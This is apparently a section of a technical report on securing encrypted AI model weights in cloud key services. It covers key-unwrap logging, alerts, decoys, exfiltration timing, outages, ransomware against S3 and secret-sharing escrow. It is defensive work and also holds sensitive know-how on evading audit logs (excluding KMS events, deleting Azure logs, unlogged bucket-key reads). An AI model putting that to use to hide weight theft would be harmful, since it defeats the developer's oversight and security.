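| Arrangement | Entries for one replica | Entries for 1,000 replicas | What the entries can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per file | 160 | 160,000 | Each file |
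| One key per checkpoint | 1 | 1,000 | The checkpoint |
| Data key already cached on the machine | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Hierarchical keyring | 1 | 1,000 | The branch key, not the files |
| Coordinator | 160 | 160 | Each file, but only the coordinator as caller |
| S3 without bucket keys, reading 50 MB pieces | 16,000 | 16 million | Each file |
| S3 with bucket keys | As few as 1, or none if S3 already holds the key | As few as 1, or none | The bucket |

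Logs are most detailed when each file has its own key. If a caller unwraps 40 file keys, those requests give access to at most 200 GB of weights. But a service whose 1,000 replicas each load the model twice a day would produce 320,000 log entries daily with file keys, compared with 2,000 with a single checkpoint key. A theft is easier to find among 2,000 entries, and the shorter log is just as informative if callers always load the whole model.

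Bucket keys make the KMS log less complete, because AWS adds no entry when a read uses a bucket key that S3 already holds. An employee who normally reads one checkpoint in a bucket could read all the others without adding an entry to the KMS log. A developer who uses bucket keys for private models therefore also needs a log of storage reads.

### Useful alerts

The most useful check compares the key unwraps in the log with the jobs that should have caused them. A model server's unwrap should come shortly after the scheduler starts a replica on that machine. The developer should match each entry to a machine and a start time rather than just count entries, because crashes and retries change the total. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* notes that entries don't appear in any particular order, so the software has to sort them first.

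Alerts on unfamiliar callers and addresses are simpler to write. They work well for model servers, which should use only a few roles from known networks, and less well for researchers who travel or start new projects.

A separate alert for old checkpoints is useful, since few jobs need last year's weights. The encryption context can identify them if it includes the training step. If it doesn't, the key material ID may help, because when the developer rotates the root key regularly, an unwrap with an old version means someone is opening an old data key.

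Alarms based on the number of requests are much weaker. The AWS Security Blog shows how to detect unusual numbers of decryption requests for one key, mainly to catch runaway programs and unexpected bills. A thief who unwraps 160 file keys adds only 0.05% to the busy service's 320,000 daily requests.

#### Combining key logs with storage and network records

Storage logs record some of the data use that key logs miss. On AWS, the customer has to switch on logging of S3 reads. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 events. If the 1,000 replicas read the model in 50 MB pieces, the 16 million log entries would cost about $16. Logging reads from a private model's bucket is therefore cheap, even if logging every bucket in the company would be too expensive.

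The same guide includes a query that totals the gigabytes each user downloaded. The query can't total uploads because the log records their size as zero. To detect weights leaving a server, the developer needs records of its network traffic. A model server normally sends out far less data than it loads. A million answers of 5 KB each total 5 GB, so 800 GB of outbound traffic should be easy to notice.

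| Unwrap | Storage read | Outbound traffic | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 800 GB | Little | A normal load, or an intruder who hasn't yet moved the weights |
| Yes | None | Little | A server with files on its own disk, or a thief who copied the encrypted files earlier |
| No | 800 GB | Little | A cached key, a backup job, or someone collecting encrypted files |
| Yes | 800 GB | Hundreds of gigabytes | A planned transfer, or theft |

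These patterns are useful only for machines the developer monitors. If a thief unwraps a key from a laptop and decrypts the weights there, the developer's network records will not cover the decryption.

#### Decoy keys

A decoy is a fake checkpoint with a tempting name and its own root key. No real job opens it, so any attempt to unwrap its data key is suspicious, and an alert on such attempts produces few false alarms. Tracebit, where Cox works, sells decoys of this general kind and watches for their use through CloudTrail.

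Decoys work best against an intruder exploring an unfamiliar account. An employee who knows which checkpoint is real will avoid them. The log must also record refused requests to use the decoy, so the decoy should be in the same account as the credentials the developer expects a thief to use.

### Protecting logs from administrators

An administrator who gives themselves permission to unwrap keys may also try to hide the evidence. On AWS, they could exclude KMS events from a trail, which removes all KMS events and leaves the customer unable to recover the missing entries for that trail. But AWS logs the exclusion, and the administrator can't exclude KMS events from the 90-day event history. A developer should set an alert for the exclusion, because the events will no longer be in the history if an investigation starts four months later.

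On Azure, the customer is responsible for the storage account that holds the logs. Microsoft tells customers to restrict access to it and lets them delete logs they no longer want. An administrator who controls both the keys and that storage account could therefore unwrap a checkpoint's keys and then delete the log entries that recorded it.

Several measures make tampering harder:

- **A separate account.** AWS can copy logs from every account in an organisation to one central bucket. If different people run the central account, a key administrator can't delete entries that have already arrived.
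- **Write-once storage.** The storage service refuses to change or delete a log file until a set date, whoever asks.
- **Signed chains.** The logging service regularly signs a digest file that lists the hashes of recent log files and links to the previous digest. A missing or altered file then breaks the chain. AWS recommends turning on its version, called log file validation.
- **A separate key for the logs.** AWS's *Encrypting CloudTrail log files, digest files, and event data stores* explains that readers then need permission to use that key as well as to read the bucket. This limits who can study the logs to learn which roles open which models.

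None of these measures can restore an entry the provider never wrote. A signed chain proves only that nobody changed the files after the provider signed them, so the customer still has to trust the provider to log every request. An external key store's proxy can keep its own log, which gives the customer a second record. AWS includes a request ID that lets the customer match entries in the two logs, and a request that appears only in the proxy's log would need an explanation.

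### Whether an alert can stop the theft

The KMS unwraps a key in milliseconds, so an alert about the unwrap always comes too late to protect the key. It may still come in time to stop the thief from finishing copying the weights. Copying the example's 800 GB (6,400 gigabits) takes 6,400 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. The table shows how much a thief would have if copying starts with the unwrap, the log entry arrives after five minutes, and staff cut the connection 30 minutes later.

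| Connection | Time to copy 800 GB | Copied when the entry arrives | Copied when staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 hours | 38 GB (5%) | 263 GB (33%) |
| 10 Gbit/s | 11 minutes | 375 GB (47%) | Everything |
| 100 Gbit/s | 64 seconds | Everything | Everything |

At 1 Gbit/s, a fast response can prevent most of the model from being copied. At 10 Gbit/s, only software that cuts the connection automatically would be quick enough, and at 100 Gbit/s the thief finishes before an average CloudTrail entry arrives. Thirty minutes is an optimistic response time. OpenAI's response on 19 July took about five and a half hours to begin, long enough to copy the 800 GB three times at 1 Gbit/s.

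Limiting outbound traffic gives staff more time to stop a theft. If the servers that can read the weights are limited to sending out 100 megabits per second, copying the model takes nearly 18 hours. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all those servers, or a thief can divide the files among 100 of them to copy them faster.

A thief who has the data keys no longer needs the KMS, so staff have to cut off the thief's network connection and access to the storage bucket. If the thief copied the encrypted files before unwrapping the keys, the theft is already complete. The developer can then use the log to identify which checkpoints the thief can read and which credentials to disable before saving the next checkpoint.

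A check before the KMS releases the key avoids the delay. The proxy for an external key store receives each request first, so the developer could program it to refuse an unwrap that doesn't match a scheduled job. A mistake in that program would also stop real servers from loading the model.

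## Outages, lost keys and malicious deletion

A developer's servers need the root key to decrypt its model, so the developer can lose access to the model if the key is lost or unavailable. In an outage, the key still exists but the servers can't use it. In an accidental loss, someone misplaces or destroys the only copy. In a malicious deletion, an attacker destroys the key or blocks access to it, perhaps to demand money.

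### Why backups of the encrypted files don't help

A root key is typically 32 bytes long. If it is lost, the KMS can't unwrap any of the data keys beneath it, and guessing it is infeasible because it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. If one root key protects a month of hourly training checkpoints of the example model, losing it makes all 720 of them, about 4 petabytes of data, permanently unreadable.

A backup contains the same encrypted files and wrapped keys as the original, so it needs the same root key. Keeping backups in different cities protects the developer against broken disks and fires, but not against the loss of the 32-byte root key. AWS doesn't record which files depend on a root key, so a developer considering deleting one has to identify those files from logs and its own inventory.

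If the key is lost or deleted while the model is running, the replicas still have the weights in memory. The developer can save a new copy encrypted under a new key, provided nobody restarts the replicas first. The optimizer state survives only if a training job is still running.

### Outages of key and identity services

A server can unwrap a data key only if its credentials, the permission check and the HSM all work. Several recent cloud failures affected the first two.

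On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, disrupted much of AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports errors in the service that issues temporary credentials, in two periods of about an hour and a half each, but doesn't mention the KMS. A model server whose credentials expired during those periods might have been unable to call the KMS even if the KMS itself was working. Customers also had trouble launching new machines for about 14 hours, while machines already running stayed healthy.

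Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 came from a permission-check fault that hindered Google's ability to authorise requests, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company. Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes the fault to code that was added two weeks earlier and never ran during its rollout. A policy change on 12 June triggered that code. According to Google's first analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, the bad update spread globally. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one took much longer.

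Five weeks later, on 18 July, a regional incident directly affected Google's key services. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists elevated errors in Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and External Key Manager for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Customers who had paid for HSM protection or kept their root keys outside Google could therefore have had the same errors as other customers.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes almost six hours in February 2026 when customers in two US regions had trouble getting managed identity tokens, which Azure servers use to prove their identity without a stored password. Retries from other software had overloaded the token service. Four days later, a power failure in the West US region caused intermittent authentication and retrieval failures in Key Vault.

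The longest outage began when drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported in March. AWS divides a region into groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that one can take over from another. But the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. On 30 April, AWS said that neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that recovery would take several more months.

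AWS keeps an ordinary root key in several zones of a single region. A developer who copied encrypted checkpoints from the UAE to Europe but left the root key in the UAE might have had intact files that nobody could open for months.

| Outage | Length | Would a copy of the key in another region have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 2 hours in most regions | Probably not, because the fault was global |
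| Google Cloud, one US region, July 2025 | 2 hours | Yes |
| AWS, Northern Virginia, October 2025 | 14 hours for new machines | Yes, with spare GPUs in the other region |
| Azure, East US and West US, 2–3 February 2026 | 6 hours | Yes, but not if the two regions were East US and West US |
| Azure, West US, 7–8 February 2026 | 20 hours | Yes |
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Months | Yes, but not if the two regions were the UAE and Bahrain |

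### What an outage does to serving and training

A serving fleet can usually keep running through a short outage because its replicas have already loaded the model. Until the outage ends, though, the company can't add replicas when demand rises or replace those that crash. Restarting healthy replicas is the worst response, because they then can't reload the weights.

Automatic health checks can make an outage worse by restarting overloaded servers. In September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, clearing caches caused about 20 times the normal traffic to a service that supports Azure OpenAI in Sweden. Each instance had to reach a database to pass its health check. The overloaded instances couldn't, so Microsoft's software kept restarting them, which put more load on the rest. Recovery began only when engineers removed the database from the check. For the same reason, a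 model server's health check shouldn't depend on the KMS.

Training is more exposed. Meta's Llama 3 job failed about once every three hours, so a similar job would have failed four or five times during AWS's 14 hours of launch problems. Any failure that needed a new machine could have stopped the whole job, leaving thousands of GPUs idle. A job that encrypts its own checkpoints also needs a new data key for each save. Without one, it can keep training, but it risks losing more work every hour. Requesting the next data key in advance would let it make at least one more save.

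A data-key cache helps less than it seems to, because it is held in memory and a crash usually erases it. A coordinator that holds readable keys could start replicas throughout an outage. Han and colleagues' system, which keeps recent checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines, could also let a training job recover from a single crash without the KMS, but both methods give an intruder more to steal.

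### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, lost the result of its 2025 election. Members voted with Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each ballot. Three trustees each held one part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts to produce a result, so no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. When one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, nobody could decrypt the result (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

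The IACR had to repeat the vote for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. It also decided that any two of the three key parts would be enough in future, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot quotes.

The trustees were experts, and the loss was an ordinary human mistake. A developer that lost the key to its only copy of a model would face a much higher cost, because it would have to retrain the model.

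### Secret sharing

The IACR's new rule is an example of threshold secret sharing, which splits a key so that any sufficiently large group of custodians can rebuild it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a polynomial. To require three shares out of five, the software picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms

f(x) = key + a·x + b·x²

The five shares are f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Any three shares determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. For example, if the key is 5 and f(x) = 5 + 2x + 3x², the first three shares are 10, 21 and 38. The custodians can recover the key by calculating 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3), which is 30 − 63 + 38 = 5. Real software does this arithmetic in a fixed, finite set of numbers so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

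Suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of losing their share. A scheme that needs all three of its shares fails if anyone loses one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. That is nearly three times the risk of loss if one person holds the whole key. A scheme that needs three shares out of five fails only if at least three custodians lose theirs, which has a probability of about 0.12%.

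The table also shows the risk of theft, assuming that each share or copy independently has a 5% chance of being stolen.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can recover the key | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two complete copies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

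A second complete copy makes loss much less likely but almost doubles the risk of theft. The five-share scheme reduces both risks by a factor of more than 40 compared with a single copy.

These figures hold only if the custodians' risks are independent. Five shares in one office can burn in the same fire, and a batch of faulty storage devices can fail together. A round of layoffs could remove three custodians in a day. The developer should keep the shares in different places, on different kinds of media, and replace a share when its custodian leaves. The custodians also need a secure machine for combining their shares, preferably an HSM, because whoever controls that machine can copy the rebuilt key.

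### Deleting, disabling and locking

An attacker can do more damage to a model by destroying its root key with one KMS command than by deleting thousands of files, because losing the key also makes the backups unreadable. The big cloud providers therefore delay the final deletion of a key. The table lists their deletion rules, drawn from AWS's documentation, Google Cloud's *Key version states*, and Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete overview* and Key Vault rules.

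| Service | Waiting period | When the customer sets it | How to recover the key | Can anyone skip the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | With each deletion request | Cancel the deletion | No |
| Google Cloud KMS | 1 to 120 days, 30 by default | When creating the key | Restore the key version, then enable it | No |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default | When creating the vault | Recover the deleted key or vault | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
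| Azure Managed HSM | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default | When creating the HSM | Recover the deleted key or HSM | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

In all four services, the key stops working as soon as someone requests its deletion. A malicious request therefore causes an immediate outage, followed by permanent loss unless the developer cancels the request in time.

On AWS, the attacker chooses the waiting period and will presumably pick seven days. Google's rule is safer against this attack because nobody can shorten the period after creating the key, although Google allows a wait of zero for keys that can only hold imported material. Azure has the longest default period, 90 days, but a user with the right permission can purge a deleted key immediately and irrecoverably unless purge protection is on, and it is off by default. Once it is on, nobody can purge the key early, not even Microsoft.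 Azure Storage requires purge protection before it will use a customer's key, but a developer who encrypts checkpoints before uploading them has to remember to turn it on.

On AWS, a developer that keeps a copy of its imported root key in a safe can still lose access to its checkpoints. Reimporting the key material works if only the material was deleted, but not if someone deleted the whole KMS key. AWS binds each symmetric ciphertext to the KMS key that produced it, so a new KMS key with identical material can't decrypt the old data keys. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* says that reimporting the original material restores a destroyed key.

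Disabling a key does less harm than deleting it, since an administrator can enable it again at any time, but an attacker might still disrupt a product launch this way.

An attacker with permission to edit the key policy can also lock the owners out. AWS checks new policies for this, but Trail of Bits shows that a caller can turn the check off with one option in the command. AWS support can restore the default policy, so a lockout alone shouldn't destroy a checkpoint. But if the attacker has also scheduled the key's deletion, the owners have as little as a week to regain control and cancel the deletion.

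### Extortion with an attacker's key

An attacker can also make a checkpoint unreadable without touching the root key. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes an extortionist, whom the security company calls Codefinger, who did this to two organisations' files in S3. The attack used a feature that lets S3 customers supply their own encryption key with each request:

1. The attacker found AWS credentials that could read and write the victim's files. Some victims had exposed theirs publicly.
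2. The attacker generated an AES-256 key and had S3 re-encrypt the files with it.
3. S3 used the key but didn't store it. AWS's log recorded only a fingerprint of the key, which is useless for decryption.
4. The attacker set the files to delete themselves within seven days and left a ransom note in each folder.

AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* says the attackers had S3 copy the files over the originals. This meant they didn't have to download anything, which matters for something as large as a model. AWS stresses that the attackers used valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in its services. The valid credentials also made their requests hard to distinguish from normal ones.

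Encrypting a checkpoint beforehand doesn't prevent this. If S3 encrypted the files under the developer's root key, the attacker needs permission to decrypt with that key, because S3 has to decrypt the files before it can re-encrypt them. If the developer encrypted the files before uploading them, S3 treats them as ordinary data, and the attacker needs only permission to read and write the bucket. The attacker then can't read the weights but can still hold them to ransom. Client-side encryption protects better against theft but makes this kind of extortion slightly easier.

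The best remedy is to restore old versions of the files. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) says victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the previous copy when someone overwrites a file. An attacker with enough permissions could delete the old versions too, so AWS also recommends keeping copies in a separate account. Backups of the encrypted files help in this case, but not when a root key is lost.

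AWS has since restricted the feature. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced in April that S3 would disable customer-supplied keys in all new buckets, and in existing buckets only if the account had no files encrypted that way. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, a customer can turn the feature back on by changing a bucket's encryption settings, so an attacker with permission to change those settings presumably can too. An attacker could also download the files, encrypt them elsewhere and upload the result. The change removes the attacker's most convenient method, but the developer still needs protected copies.

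### Copies of the root key in several regions

AWS lets customers create a multi-region key, which has the same key material in each region they choose. A developer can then wrap a data key in Virginia and unwrap it in Ireland, provided they have copied the encrypted files and wrapped keys there.

Multi-region keys also slow down a malicious deletion. AWS won't delete the primary copy while any replica exists, and the waiting period for the primary starts only when the last replica is gone. An attacker who picks the shortest period each time therefore needs at least 14 days to destroy every copy. But according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the primary stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so servers need to be able to switch to a replica.

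All the copies are in the same AWS account, so an attacker who takes over the account can attack them all. AWS says that closing the account makes its keys inaccessible.

### Two independent root keys

To survive the loss of an account, the developer can wrap each data key twice, under root keys in different accounts or with different cloud providers. Either root key can then open the checkpoint.

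The two wrapped copies of the data key have to be separate. If the developer wraps the data key under one root key and then wraps the result under the other, as AWS does with external key stores, decrypting the checkpoint requires both root keys. If each root key has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the checkpoint is 0.01% with separate copies and almost 2% with nested wrapping.

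The developer has to add the second wrapped copy of the data key before anything goes wrong, because doing so requires the unencrypted data key. It also has to either use client-side encryption or keep a second copy of each file in another storage account that encrypts it under a different root key.

### Offline escrow

AWS doesn't let customers export a root key that it generated, so they can't put that key in escrow, which means leaving it with trusted custodians for emergencies. They can create a separate recovery key pair instead. Each training server then wraps its data keys twice, once under the usual root key and once under the recovery public key. The developer splits the recovery private key into five shares and keeps them offline, so an intruder on a training server would find only the public key.

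Recovery copies may be stored for years, so the December warning about public-key methods applies to them. The developer should use a quantum-resistant method if its software supports one.

Azure Managed HSM requires a form of escrow, since Microsoft can't recover the HSM cluster without the customer's recovery file and private keys. Microsoft advises customers to record who holds each key, review the records when staff change, and make sure enough holders can meet in an emergency.

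### Alarms and restore drills

An alarm is much more useful against deletion than against theft, because AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, which leaves time to respond. AWS logs the deletion request, and Google can send an alert when someone schedules a key for destruction. Trail of Bits also recommends organisation-wide rules that forbid deletion. On Google Cloud, an organisation can set a minimum waiting period for new keys and require administrators to disable a key before destroying it, according to Google's *Control key version destruction*.

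AWS can also raise an alarm when a program tries to use a key that is awaiting deletion. The alarm catches a mistake only if something tries to use the key during the waiting period. If engineers open an archived checkpoint once a year, a 30-day wait will probably pass without a failed request. Google gives the example of a process that runs every quarter, and advises keeping the key disabled until that process has finished successfully before deleting it.

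A restore drill finds problems that alarms miss. The developer picks an old checkpoint and tries to load it in a clean account, using only the backups and the recovery keys. The drill might show that the backup omitted the wrapped data keys, or that two of the five custodians have left the company. On Azure, it might show that servers still can't use a recovered vault, because Microsoft doesn't restore the vault's role assignments.

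Drills are especially important with public-key wrapping. AWS warns that after someone deletes a private key, anyone with the public key can keep encrypting data without a warning or error. A training job could therefore spend months saving checkpoints whose recovery copies nobody can open.

### The cost in security

Each of these defences gives a thief another way to reach the weights. A root key in a second region needs a policy as strict as the original's. A second cloud provider has its own administrators and support staff, and its KMS may not be able to check which software a server is running. An offline recovery key bypasses the KMS, so custodians who combine their shares can decrypt a checkpoint without an attestation check or an entry in the provider's log.

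The right balance depends on what the developer would lose. Once newer checkpoints exist, an hourly checkpoint is usually worth about an hour of training, so it hardly needs escrow. The final weights of a flagship model may represent months of work, so a second root key and a five-share recovery key seem worth the extra risk. Using a different recovery key for each model limits what three dishonest custodians could decrypt.

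### Deleting a key to retire a model

A developer may want to make a model unrecoverable, perhaps because it is dangerous or a contract requires its removal. Deleting the model's root key achieves this, but the safeguards against malicious deletion also delay legitimate deletion. On AWS, the developer has to wait at least seven days, during which an administrator can restore the key. After Google destroys a key, the customer can't recover it, but the key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days.

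Other copies can keep the model recoverable for much longer:

- **Cached keys and loaded weights.** The developer has to shut down every machine that holds either, and detach any encrypted disks.
- **A second root key.** If the developer wrapped the data keys twice, it has to delete both root keys.
- **Escrowed shares.** With five shares, at least three custodians must destroy theirs, and nobody can prove that a custodian didn't make a copy.
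- **HSM backups.** AWS doesn't remove a deleted key from the backups of a customer's CloudHSM cluster, so the customer has to find and delete every backup that might contain it.
- **Imported key material.** On Google Cloud, a forgotten copy of an imported root key could bring the model back.

A developer who may have to retire a model should give it its own root key and recovery key from the start, and record where every copy goes. If several models share a recovery key, the custodians can't destroy it to retire one model without losing emergency access to the others.
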